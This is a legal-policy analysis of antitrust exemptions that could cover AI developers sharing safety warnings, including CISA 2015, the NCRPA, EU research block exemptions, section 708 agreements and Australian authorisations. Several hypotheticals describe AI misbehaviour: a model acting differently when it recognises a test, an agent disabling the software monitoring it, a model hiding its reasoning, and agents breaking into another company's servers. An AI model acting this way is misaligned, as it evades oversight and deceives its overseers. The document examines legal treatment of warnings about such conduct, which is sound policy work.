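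The argument for applying the exemption is strongest when the copier has to get around access restrictions. A developer that checks identities and blocks users in certain countries is arguably using security controls, and a copier who uses hijacked accounts or forged identities is defeating them. Information about a method of defeating a security control is a cyber threat indicator.

The argument against treating this copying as a cybersecurity threat is that the model is doing what its developer built it to do, which is answer questions, often for a paying customer. The copier does not take the weights or disrupt the service for anyone else. To find a breach of confidentiality, a court would have to treat the model's abilities as information in the system, which the copier extracts one answer at a time. If a customer with a genuine account only breaks a rule against training other models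 on the answers, the developer has a contract dispute and probably not a cybersecurity threat. The exclusion for consumer terms of service may not apply to a business account, but the customer's conduct would still have to meet the main definition of a cybersecurity threat.

The exemption therefore probably covers sharing information about a campaign run through hijacked accounts, but probably not about one run through honest accounts. A developer may not know which kind it is facing until it has compared its data with other developers' data, yet its lawyers have to decide beforehand whether the comparison is legally safe. This may help explain why the Frontier Model Forum's members have been so cautious about the subject.

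Under the exemption, a developer could send rivals the details of suspicious accounts, but sending its whole user base for comparison would come close to exchanging customer lists. The exemption is also much less likely to protect a joint decision to turn a customer away. If developers agreed that none of them would serve a suspected copier, they would risk a claim that they had organised a boycott.

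#### A finding that a model evades oversight

Suppose, finally, that researchers find that a model behaves well when it recognises a test but breaks its rules at other times, and they want to warn other developers who use similar training methods. The exemption almost certainly does not apply, because the Act is not about dangerous product defects like this one, and nobody has tried to damage a computer system or the information in it.

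If an AI model attacks something, however, details of the attack can be cyber threat indicators. Details of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, for example, would qualify, because the definition of a threat refers to an "action" and does not require a human attacker.

An agent that switches off the software monitoring it falls somewhere between these cases. The Act defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control. If the monitor counts as a security control, a model's tendency to disable it fits that definition rather well. But the antitrust provision also requires the exchange to help against a cybersecurity threat, which involves an *unauthorised* effort to cause damage. The company started the agent itself and gave it access to the system, so its lawyers would have to argue that the agent went beyond what the company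 had authorised. A court might well accept that argument, but a cautious company lawyer would hesitate to let researchers share information with a rival on that basis.

Stolen weights and agents that hack other companies fit the Act's definitions fairly easily, so Just Security goes too far in concluding that the Act does not cover the current risks from AI. Its conclusion is about right for deception and other risks that come from how a model behaves. Companies that share a warning outside the exemption lose the certainty that the Act provides, but the warning is still judged under the ordinary rule of reason and would probably be lawful if it were purely technical.

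### Ten years, then a few months at a time

Under its sunset clause, the Act was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

| Measure | Keeps the Act in force until | Gap before it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, December 2015 | 30 September 2025 | – |
| Extension of 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | Six weeks |
| Funding law of 3 February 2026 | 30 September 2026 | About four days |
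| Stopgap funding law for fiscal year 2027 | 11 December 2026 | None |
| House stopgap bill of 8 December 2026 (proposed) | Probably 19 March 2027 | None, if it passes in time |

The first gap coincided with a government shutdown, which prevented Congress from acting sooner, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. The second lasted only from 30 January, when the Act was due to end, to 3 February, when a funding law renewed it (Inside Privacy, 2026). The renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company that had kept sharing through the autumn therefore gained protection afterwards, but it could not have counted on that in October.

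Congress then used a stopgap funding law to move the date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, the House introduced another stopgap bill that includes an extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The new date is probably 19 March 2027, which replaces 11 December 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026).

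On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups, including the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce, asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defence authorisation bill, which would protect sharing through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House's version of the bill included the renewal, but the Senate's did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). It is unclear whether the renewal survived in the later text of 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

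### What happened to sharing during the lapse

Lawyers predicted that companies would share less once the protections ended. Mayer Brown (2025) wrote that exchanges "may be chilled". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told companies to check immediately whether they could keep sharing. The legal risk had grown most for exchanges between private companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*.

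None of this measures what companies did. The Congressional Research Service updated its paper on the Act in May 2026, six months after the longer lapse, but wrote only that companies "may be less willing" to share without protection. It also warned that the market for outside cybersecurity services might collapse if the Act expired. The paper gives no figures from the lapse to support either warning.

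Even good figures would be hard to interpret. The government's Automated Indicator Sharing system sends threat data directly between computers, but it mainly distributes indicators from government agencies. A count of its messages, the most obvious measure, would therefore reveal little about exchanges between rivals, which are what the antitrust exemption protects. The government was also shut down during the same six weeks, so a fall in messages to or from federal agencies could have come from staff absences as easily as from lawyers' caution.

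It is also unclear whether antitrust risk alone would stop companies from sharing. The agencies' 2014 reasoning did not depend on the Act, so sharing a purely technical warning was probably as lawful in October 2025 as it had been in September. But companies lost several protections at once, so a general counsel worried about privacy suits might have stopped an exchange that raised no antitrust problem. The lapse would be useful evidence for the AI debate if someone surveyed companies about what they stopped sharing and why.

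### Deadlines without a review

One argument for an expiry date, made by a specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US: CISA 2015 Safe Harbor at Risk* (2025), is that a permanent statute could lock in rules that no longer suit the technology. A deadline makes Congress look at the law again, as the 2025 deadline did to some extent. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds introduced an extension bill in April 2025, and a House committee approved its own renewal bill in September.

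According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could add AI to the Act's definitions or make the wording general enough to cover new technology. It could also require some companies to share information, which the Act currently only permits. Not all of the suggested changes are necessary. The Service says the definitions do not explicitly cover industrial control systems, but the definition of an information system names them.

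Congress has extended the Act without taking up any of these choices or settling how it should apply to AI. The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. Paul says the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the Act's initials, threatened free speech, and he wants new limits on the agency in return for supporting a long renewal. The dispute is not about whether competitors abuse the antitrust exemption or still need it. It may end in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Maggie Hassan is expected to replace Paul as chair.

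Supporters of renewal have not asked for much of a review either. In their letter, the business groups argue that renewal is urgent because advanced AI can find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed". Trump administration officials have asked for a straightforward extension. If Congress changed only the date, to 2035, it would keep definitions that leave it unclear whether the exemption covers some of the main AI warnings for another decade, even though AI is being cited as a reason to renew.

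Official reviews of the Act have concentrated on privacy, the main worry in the 2015 debate. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews did not find that anyone had shared personal information in violation of the Act. Its paper cites no comparable review of whether companies have harmed competition, for example by using security meetings to discuss prices or shut out a rival.

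Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that the short extensions make it hard for companies to plan lawful sharing over the long term. A company may need months to set up a sharing arrangement, with contracts, staff and secure connections, and the stopgap now in force added only about ten weeks. So far, the expiry date has served mainly as a bargaining tool. If the exemption lapses, every company loses its protection, even for exchanges nobody objects to, so a senator who wants something else can gain leverage by withholding consent to an extension. The process doesn't require anyone to check whether the exemption has worked.

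## Research partnerships: the US law of 1984, the withdrawn guidelines and the EU market-share limit

The cybersecurity exemption covers warnings about attacks, but it gives little help to two developers who want to study together why their models deceive people. US companies can use the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), for joint research. It has no expiry date, but its protection is weaker than the cybersecurity exemption's because research partnerships remain subject to antitrust law. The European Union does exempt joint research by competitors if their combined market share is small enough.

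### A law for competing with Japan

In the early 1980s US electronics companies became interested in research consortia as a way to compete with Japan, as Miyata (1999) describes in *The Case Study of Research Consortia in the U.S. Electronics Industry*. One of them was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), whose programme included chip design tools and new ways to package chips for next-generation computers. Multinational Monitor (1984) described MCC as an unprecedented challenge to antitrust law, even if it kept to basic research. The Department of Justice had informally let MCC go ahead, but private plaintiffs could still sue. According to Felstead, supporters of a statute argued that the threat of lawsuits and per se illegality was holding back American technology. Congress passed the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* in October of that year.

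It is hard to tell how much research the Act produced. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) reports a general assumption that the Act helped stimulate consortia, and cites MCC, which had a budget of about $55 million a year, as one of the first ventures formed under it. But MCC already had a research programme in January 1984, nine months before the Act passed, so its example is weak evidence that companies needed a statute. Opponents of joint research thought it would dampen the competition that innovation needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D*.

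### What the Act provides

The original Act covered ventures in which two or more parties study phenomena, develop or test basic engineering techniques, build and test prototypes, or exchange research information. If someone sues over such a venture under federal antitrust law or a similar state law, the court must apply the rule of reason rather than treat the venture as illegal per se. A defendant who wins can recover legal costs if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

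These two protections are automatic, as the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains, but the limit on damages applies only if the venture files a notification. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, the venture has to send the Department and the FTC the names of its parties and a description of its nature and objectives. The government then has 30 days to publish a notice in its official journal, the Federal Register, naming the parties and describing the work in general terms. Once the notice appears, or the 30 days run out, anyone who sues over conduct within the scope of the notification can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. The venture must file again within 90 days of any change in its membership.

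The agencies do not approve or reject the venture. They can still sue, and a company cannot cite their silence in court as evidence that it did nothing wrong.

The Act's definition of a venture leaves out several activities that companies might try to pass off as research:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, prices or marketing that the research does not reasonably require;
- agreeing to restrict what a party makes or sells;
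- agreeing to restrict a party's other research, unless this is reasonably necessary to prevent the misuse of confidential information or of the venture's results.

These activities are not necessarily illegal. Courts judge them under ordinary antitrust law, with treble damages.

The Act has no market share limit, so it applies equally to a partnership between two start-ups and to one that includes every company in an industry. Even so, it is less vulnerable to market change than most exemptions, because it guarantees that courts will judge a research partnership under the rule of reason, but not that they will find it lawful. If a partnership becomes harmful after most of its rivals have disappeared, a court can take that into account and condemn it.

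### Factories in 1993 and standards bodies in 2004

The 1984 Act gave companies some legal protection if they invented a new chip together, but they lost it if they built a factory together to make the chip. By the early 1990s a number of academics and business leaders thought the Act did not go far enough, according to *Encouraging Production Joint Ventures* (1992). The main change in industry was higher costs. In *Statement on Joint Production Venture Legislation*, President Clinton (1993) said that developing and producing high-tech goods had become "enormously expensive". Three months later, in *Remarks on Signing the National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, he predicted that the cost and skills required would increasingly exceed any single company's resources. Companies were also under pressure to bring products to market faster.

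Congress extended the Act to joint production through the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. A production venture gets the limit on damages only if its main factories are in the United States and its owners are American or come from countries that treat American companies equally in such ventures. Competitors generally cannot use the Act to combine their existing factories, unless the venture uses them to make a new product or apply a new technology.

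In its findings on the amendments, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, Congress said that companies may have mistakenly thought antitrust law was blocking useful ventures, and that clarification would help. AI developers who want to run joint tests make much the same argument today.

The 2004 extension to standards bodies followed a change in government purchasing. In 1995 Congress had required federal agencies to use privately written technical standards wherever practicable, and these replaced thousands of the government's own. Standards written by government bodies are generally safe from antitrust challenge, but private ones often lacked this protection. Plaintiffs could name the organisations that wrote them as co-defendants, and even those with little chance of losing had limited money for lawyers. Congress feared that these organisations would cut back their work.

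The companies that sit on standards committees got no new protection. Congress reasoned that a standards organisation, unlike its members, does not stand to benefit from an antitrust violation. If an AI developer's employee helps write an illegal standard that benefits the developer, both remain exposed to treble damages.

Congress has extended the Act twice, each time in response to a real change, to cover companies that want to produce something together or agree on technical standards. Both times, it kept the ban on restricting output.

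### How well the Act fits AI safety work

Felstead thinks the Act probably covers developers who exchange robustness benchmarks or jointly design red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. That seems right, since both involve systematic study and the exchange of research information. The same reasoning should cover tests of unreleased models. The developers could not discuss prices, and could mention a planned release date only if the test required it, for example because the testers had to finish before the launch.

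The provisions on standards are less useful. To qualify, an organisation has to be open, balance different interests, hear appeals and work by consensus. The Frontier Model Forum is a group of large developers, so it would have trouble showing that no single group dominates its decisions. A broader organisation could qualify, but it might be slow. Congress found that private bodies typically reaffirm or revise standards every three to five years. Open-weight models now match the hacking ability of the best closed models within months.

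The notification procedure suits formal ventures better than urgent contact between researchers. Suppose a researcher discovers that a model has learned to hide its reasoning, and phones someone at a rival company who trains models in a similar way. They have no written agreement, so there is nothing to notify and no limit on damages. The Act's guarantee of the rule of reason may not cover the call either, because it applies to anyone "making or performing a contract" for a joint venture, wording that Felstead points out is narrower than the Act's definition of a joint venture. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a purely technical call anyway, but the Act would not require it to.

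Developers could avoid much of this by signing a standing agreement on emergency contact and notifying it in advance. They could also sign an agreement, start work and file within 90 days of signing, because the limit on damages applies to any lawsuit filed after the notice takes effect, apparently even one about earlier conduct. But they would have to guess the right scope. A notification about "testing for cyber capabilities" might not cover a call about deception, and one broad enough to cover everything would raise doubts about what the companies were really doing. The cybersecurity exemption, by contrast, lets companies share a qualifying warning without filing anything.

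A joint pause falls outside the Act because developers who agree not to release a model restrict the distribution of a product, and those who agree not to train one restrict each other's research. Felstead proposes an amendment that would allow restrictions on output if they are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. The developers would have to agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, and could invoke the exception only for specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous ability. Felstead presents this as a starting point and leaves open who would do the reviewing. Congress would probably also have to change the separate exclusion for restrictions on research, or the amendment might protect a delayed release but not a pause in training.

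Even with both changes, a pause would get less protection than its supporters probably expect. It would escape the per se rule and treble damages, but developers could still lose in court. The Act directs courts to weigh factors "affecting competition", and under *Professional Engineers* a safety benefit does not offset harm to competition. To make a pause reasonably safe from lawsuits, Congress would have to either let courts count its safety benefits or exempt it altogether.

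### The two safety zones of 2000

Companies also want to know whether the government is likely to sue them in the first place. In 2000 the Department of Justice and the FTC answered this in their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines had two safe harbours, known as safety zones:

- **Market share.** The collaboration and its participants together had no more than 20% of each market that it might affect.
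- **Research.** At least three other independently controlled research efforts could serve as close substitutes for the collaboration's own.

The share limit rests on the idea that small companies cannot raise prices much, because customers would go elsewhere. The limit works poorly for research, since a laboratory with no sales can be an important competitor in inventing the next product. The research zone therefore counted rival research efforts instead of sales. It protected collaborations only from objections about competition in research, so the agencies could still object if a collaboration affected prices.

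The market-share safety zone did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, agreements the agencies would challenge without a detailed market analysis, or collaborations that amounted to mergers. For example, it would not have protected two tiny developers who agreed to stop selling their models. Outside the zones, the agencies promised in the guidelines to apply the rule of reason to restrictions reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project.

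The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024 without a replacement or a transition period. They said the guidelines no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. They also objected that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, replies that the agencies never presented the zones as changing the law and used them only to tell companies which collaborations were unlikely to be investigated. ICLE's argument is stronger, because an agency with limited staff has to ignore most collaborations anyway and can easily say which ones.

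Two FTC commissioners dissented from the withdrawal of the guidelines. Melissa Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark", and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, argued that companies need to know the agency's position. His current doubts about an exemption for AI companies are consistent with that argument, because guidelines do not exempt anyone from the law.

AI developers still cooperated after the guidelines were withdrawn. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement and the joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic both date from 2025.

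### What commenters want in a replacement

On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Comments were due by 24 April, according to the FTC. The questions covered algorithmic pricing, joint licensing and the sharing of data, including AI training data and information about cyber threats.

In a comment that discusses AI in some detail, ICLE recommends bringing back the 20% limit, adding a 25% limit for research, and allowing a two-year grace period for partnerships that outgrow the limits. It also proposes two safe harbours that would apply regardless of market share. One would cover technical information about cyber threats. The other would cover shared data, including AI training data, if an independent third party runs the arrangement, the data are aggregated or anonymised and exclude current commercial information, and other companies can join on equal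 terms.

These proposals do not fit ICLE's own examples very well. ICLE uses the joint test by OpenAI and Anthropic to illustrate how uncertainty holds back cooperation, but the two companies earn about 60% of the industry's revenue, so neither share limit would protect them. The other example is an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information on adversarial distillation without being sure how much the law allowed. ICLE's harbour for cyber threats might help with that if distillation counts as a cyber threat, which is uncertain. The data-sharing harbour would not help much, because anonymised data are of little use for identifying a fraudulent account, and a group that tracks suspected copiers can hardly offer them membership on equal terms.

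Other contributors were less specific about AI. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* suggests that the agencies could address AI but should avoid rules so detailed that they stifle useful collaboration. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, a survey published in July 2026, several antitrust experts wanted safe harbours back, partly because lawyers can advise clients more easily when they can cite a clear limit. One of them thought general standards for information sharing would be enough, without fixed numbers of competitors.

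The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July and had apparently published no draft by early December 2026. A senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Developers, however, want to know what is allowed before they propose anything ambitious, so each side is waiting for the other.

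### Asking about a single plan

Companies can break this deadlock by submitting a specific plan to the Department of Justice for a business review letter or to the FTC for an advisory opinion.

In July 2020, for example, the Department reviewed Avanci, a platform that licensed 5G wireless patents from many owners at once. It concluded that the platform was unlikely to harm competition, partly because each owner could still license its patents separately. AI developers could similarly describe a testing programme and promise that each company would remain free to release its model whatever the result, which would distinguish the programme from an agreement to delay releases.

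One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey thought that a business review letter would suit AI safety well, but had little confidence in the present agencies. Another asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Felstead considers letters more onerous than guidelines and suggests that the Department could invite developers to apply for them. Letters deal with proposed conduct, so they can't help a researcher with an urgent warning. But they could approve the procedure for such warnings in advance, which is probably the quickest way for developers to get an official answer without waiting for new guidelines or an act of Congress.

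### The European conditions

EU law has a general exception for beneficial agreements in the treaty itself. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph lifts the prohibition if an agreement meets four conditions:

1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
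2. It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It imposes only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. It does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet all four conditions, and prove it if someone challenges them. The exception leaves more room for safety arguments than *Professional Engineers* does, because a safer model can count as technical progress. Joint testing by the leading developers could well qualify, since they would still compete on everything else. A general pause would be much harder to justify. The developers would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and if all the leading ones took part, little competition in new models would remain. They would also have to explain how customers who wait longer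 for better models get a fair share of a benefit that goes largely to the wider public.

A block exemption spares companies this analysis by exempting a category of agreements that meet stated conditions. The current one for research, Commission Regulation 2023/1066, took effect on 1 July 2023 and expires on 30 June 2035. Competitors who do research together qualify if they all have full access to the final results and their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25% when they sign. If their share later rises above 25%, the exemption continues for two calendar years after the year in which this happens. Research partnerships above the limit can still be legal, but each has to meet the four treaty conditions individually.

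An agreement loses the exemption entirely if it contains certain restrictions, however small the parties. Competitors may not fix prices or limit output or sales, with some exceptions for products that they make or sell jointly. They may not prevent each other from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the project is over. During the project, they can agree to research that field only together. On this point, the EU rule is more generous than the US Act, which excludes most restrictions on a party's other research.

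The European Commission, the EU's executive, can withdraw the exemption from an agreement that turns out not to meet the treaty conditions, and a national authority can do the same for its own territory. One ground for withdrawal is that the partnership substantially restricts competition in innovation. In a 2022 draft, the Commission proposed requiring at least three competing research efforts besides the partnership's own, a numerical test much like the American research zone. It dropped the test from the final regulation, leaving the authorities to deal with such cases by withdrawal. This power works as a material-change clause, which lets an authority alter or revoke an exemption when the circumstances behind it have changed. It gives companies less certainty than a fixed count would, but they do not automatically lose protection because of changes elsewhere in the market.

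### Five developers and three tests

In a hypothetical market, five AI developers each do their own research. A has 35% of sales, B has 25%, C has 20%, D has 12% and E has 8%. The table applies the two American safety zones and the European limit to agreements between them.

| Parties to the agreement | Combined share | US share limit (20%) | Outside rivals (US minimum: 3) | EU share limit (25%) |
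|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 20% | Passes | 3: passes | Passes |
| C and E | 28% | Fails | 3: passes | Fails |
| A and B | 60% | Fails | 3: passes | Fails |
| A and B, after D and E merge | 60% | Fails | 2: fails | Fails |
| C, D and E | 40% | Fails | 2: fails | Fails |
| All five | 100% | Fails | 0: fails | Fails |

D and E are the only pair that passes either share limit, and their combined share is exactly at the American one. If their research succeeds and that share rises to 27% in 2027, they lose protection under the American limit but keep the European exemption until the end of 2029.

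Under the American research count, by contrast, every pair passes, including the two market leaders, because three rivals remain outside. Felstead doubts that either safety zone would help frontier developers. He is right about the share limit but too pessimistic about the count, since a partnership between Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out exactly three of the five companies usually listed as frontier developers. The agencies would still have to accept each of the three as a close substitute, and they might not count a developer that relied on distilling other companies' models.

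A and B can lose their protection without doing anything. If D and E merge, A and B have only two independent rivals left, and their research partnership fails the test it passed before. No other pair can pass either, because any two of the four remaining companies leave only two outside. Even the smallest possible pair, C and the merged company, has 40% of sales and exceeds both share limits. ICLE's proposed grace period would not help A and B, since it covers rising market shares, not a drop in the number of rivals.

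An agreement among all five can never pass, because its members have 100% of the market however they divide the sales, and they leave no rivals outside. It would meet the American count only if three new developers entered the market and stayed out of the agreement. It would meet the share limits only if the newcomers won at least 80% of sales under the American rule, or 75% under the European one.

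This result is sensible for a joint product, because customers would have nowhere else to go, but it makes little sense for a safety warning. If A discovers a training method that makes models deceptive, it is best for all five to know, and telling them takes nothing away from customers. Yet A would stay within the American research zone if it told one rival and leave it if it told two. Size limits are useful for deciding which companies may develop something together, but a safe harbour for warnings has to depend on what the companies tell each other, as the cybersecurity exemption does.

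## Exemptions under government supervision: US defence agreements and Australian authorisations

A safe harbour sets its conditions in advance for everyone. Officials can instead examine each agreement before it gains protection and supervise it afterwards. This lets them permit conduct too risky to allow under a general rule, possibly including a joint delay. The United States does this for national defence under section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Australia's competition authority does it for agreements in almost any industry.

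### How a section 708 agreement starts

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to secure military supplies. Section 708 (50 U.S.C. § 4558) provides for "voluntary agreements" among companies. Only the government can start one, and the President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the President, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence. Three AI developers who wrote and signed their own pact would have no protection, because the section covers only agreements "initiated by the President".

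The usual procedure has four steps:

1. At least ten days before consulting companies, the official in charge consults the Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice, and the FTC. The Attorney General must approve the consultation.
2. The official gives at least seven days' public notice of a meeting to draft the agreement. The Department and the FTC take part, and the public can attend unless the subject is, for example, classified or a trade secret. The official must keep a verbatim transcript.
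3. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
4. The Attorney General finds in writing that the purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" by a less anticompetitive agreement, or without any agreement, and publishes the finding.

Participants carry out the agreement through "plans of action", which describe what they will actually do. Each plan needs its own certificate and finding.

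The Attorney General's finding must address whether the agreement is necessary, which requires looking for milder alternatives, but it need not conclude that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. *Professional Engineers* does not bar this protection, since Congress granted it.

Congress has extended the Act's definition of "national defense" to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Until 2009, section 708 agreements had to serve preparedness programmes and the expansion of supply beyond essential civilian needs, which an agreement to hold back a product could hardly do. Congress then replaced that wording with "national defense" alone. An agreement to delay an AI product could now arguably qualify if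 the delay protected the power grid, although the recent agreements have all aimed to make more goods or transport available.

### The defence and how long it lasts

A participant sued under federal antitrust law, or a similar state law, can use the agreement as an affirmative defence. The participant must prove that it followed the rules and that its conduct was within the scope of the agreement or plan. The government must also have "authorized and actively supervised" the arrangement. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the participant acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

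Section 708 also gives a company a defence to a contract claim if it broke the contract mainly because of something it did in an emergency to carry out an agreement made under the section. The cybersecurity and joint-research laws offer no such defence for a delay. A developer that had promised a customer a new model by a certain date might need this defence as much as the antitrust one.

In return, participants accept close supervision. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. Participants must keep minutes and other records and let the official in charge, the Department and the FTC inspect them. If a developer were sued, both it and the plaintiff could use these records as evidence of whether it had stayed within the agreement.

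An agreement expires after five years (before 2009, the limit was two years) unless the official and the Attorney General repeat the certificate and the finding. Either of them can change or end it at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC. The defence then immediately stops covering new conduct, but earlier conduct stays protected. The Department and the FTC must study whether the agreements eliminate competition or concentrate economic power, and the Attorney General must report the results to Congress every year.

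Section 708 does not expire with the rest of the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists it among four provisions outside the Act's sunset clause, which was most recently set to take effect on 30 September 2026. Most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, but section 708 remained in force. The definition of "national defense" is not one of the four provisions, so if the rest of the Act lapsed again, lawyers could dispute whether an agreement to protect civilian infrastructure still qualified.

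### The COVID-19 agreement

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is the only agency that GAO found to have started a new voluntary agreement between 2018 and 2024. The agreement was meant to coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies during the pandemic.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | FEMA begins work on the agreement |
| 12 May 2020 | FEMA announces a public meeting and asks for comments |
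| 21 May 2020 | FEMA holds the meeting |
| 17 August 2020 | FEMA publishes the final text, after 34 comments |
| October 2020 | Participants hold their first meeting to carry out the agreement |
| 8 December 2020 | FEMA publishes the first plan of action, for protective equipment |
| May 2021 | FEMA activates four more plans, for test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases |

Participants joined at FEMA's invitation and, according to a FEMA fact sheet, included distributors, manufacturers and industry associations. AdvaMed, a trade association for medical device makers, asked at the May meeting to become a party. FEMA replied that it would invite relevant organisations "at the appropriate time", MedTech Dive reported. Under FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), FEMA and the Attorney General could each remove a participant at any time.

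Companies that signed the agreement could coordinate only after they also joined a particular plan, and FEMA kept the final decision on what they did under it. A plan could let manufacturers divide up production or help FEMA decide which hospitals should receive scarce goods first, either of which could look like cartel conduct if ordinary competitors did it.

FEMA also tried to limit what competitors learned about one another. Companies would normally send commercially sensitive data to FEMA, which would combine and anonymise the figures before passing them on. Companies could exchange such data directly only when necessary and under FEMA's close supervision. When they left a plan, they were expected to delete what they had received, except for records they had to keep. A similar arrangement could work for AI developers reporting unreleased models' test results, if the agency collecting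 the results could understand them.

The agreement achieved little, mainly because it was late. FEMA officials and industry representatives told GAO that it came too late to have a meaningful impact and duplicated other work. By the end of September 2020, before the participants first met, agencies had used another part of the Act to give 43 medical contracts and orders priority over other customers' orders, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

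Setting up the agreement took about six months. FEMA blamed the delay partly on the statutory waiting periods, which total only 17 days, and in November 2024 it asked Congress for more flexibility in emergencies. Lack of staff is probably a better explanation for much of the rest. FEMA's Defense Production Act office had four full-time employees, and many of the 26 people it borrowed during the pandemic needed training. FEMA officials say they could set up a similar agreement faster next time.

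Work under the agreement declined well before it was due to end. The protective-equipment group met through spring 2021 and produced recommendations. The groups on devices, test kits and drugs met between June and August 2021 and found nothing that required further meetings. Participants in a later plan for transporting medical supplies met on 2 March 2022, but FEMA cancelled the next six meetings because transport had improved and other efforts were under way, according to its *Meetings to Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708* (2022). FEMA said the agreement would run until 17 August 2025 unless the Attorney General approved an extension, and the antitrust defence remained available for years after the meetings stopped.

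Two older agreements have worked better. The Department of Transportation has used them since the 1980s and 1990s to make sure that cargo transport and refuelling ships would be available in a war, and has renewed them every five years. Its officials told GAO that the agreements help industry and the military plan together. FEMA had to write its agreement during an emergency, without the decades of preparation that the department has had.

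### Authorisation in Australia

Under Australia's Competition and Consumer Act 2010, companies can start the process themselves by applying to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) for authorisation, which protects specified conduct from legal action under the competition provisions it covers. Without authorisation, the same conduct could lead to heavy penalties and, for cartel conduct, prison.

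To authorise a cartel agreement, such as one to restrict output, the ACCC must be satisfied that the likely benefit to the public outweighs the likely detriment. Almost anything of value to the community can count as a benefit, including better health or safety. The ACCC compares what is likely to happen with the agreement to what is likely to happen without it. If three companies would each have withdrawn a dangerous product anyway, their agreement to withdraw it adds little benefit.

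The ACCC publishes the application, asks customers and competitors for comments, and issues a draft decision before the final one. Anyone with a sufficient interest can ask a specialist tribunal to review the outcome. The ACCC has six months to decide, though it can sometimes extend this period. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the application as granted.

Six months is too long to wait in an emergency, so the ACCC can grant interim authorisation while it considers an application. In March 2020 it took days to let the large supermarket chains coordinate on supplies of food and household goods, though they still could not agree on retail prices. FEMA began work on its agreement in April and did not publish the text until August.

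The ACCC can attach conditions to an authorisation, which normally lasts for a fixed period, often five years. To renew it, the companies must apply again and show that the benefits still outweigh the harm.

The ACCC can also revoke an authorisation early, or replace it with a different one, if the applicant supplied false or misleading information, someone broke a condition, or there has been "a material change of circumstances". It must first invite comments, and if anyone objects to revocation, it can revoke only if the conduct would now fail the test for a new authorisation. Companies therefore have some protection against a sudden change of policy, but they can still lose an exemption that was justified when they received it.

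#### The end of the infant formula agreement

In 1992 manufacturers and importers of infant formula agreed not to advertise it to the Australian public. The agreement was meant to protect breastfeeding, but it also stopped the companies from competing through advertising. It is a useful comparison for AI because the companies limited competition to protect health, and the authorities approved the agreement and renewed their approval several times.

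In early 2025 the ACCC refused to renew its authorisation of an agreement between infant formula companies to restrict their advertising. The agreement covered formula for babies under one year old, but companies could still advertise milk for toddlers. They often used similar names and packaging for both, so an advertisement for one product could promote the other. The agreement did not bind retailers, and much marketing had moved online. A review for the health department had also concluded that voluntary self-regulation was no longer fit for purpose, and the government planned to replace it with mandatory rules.

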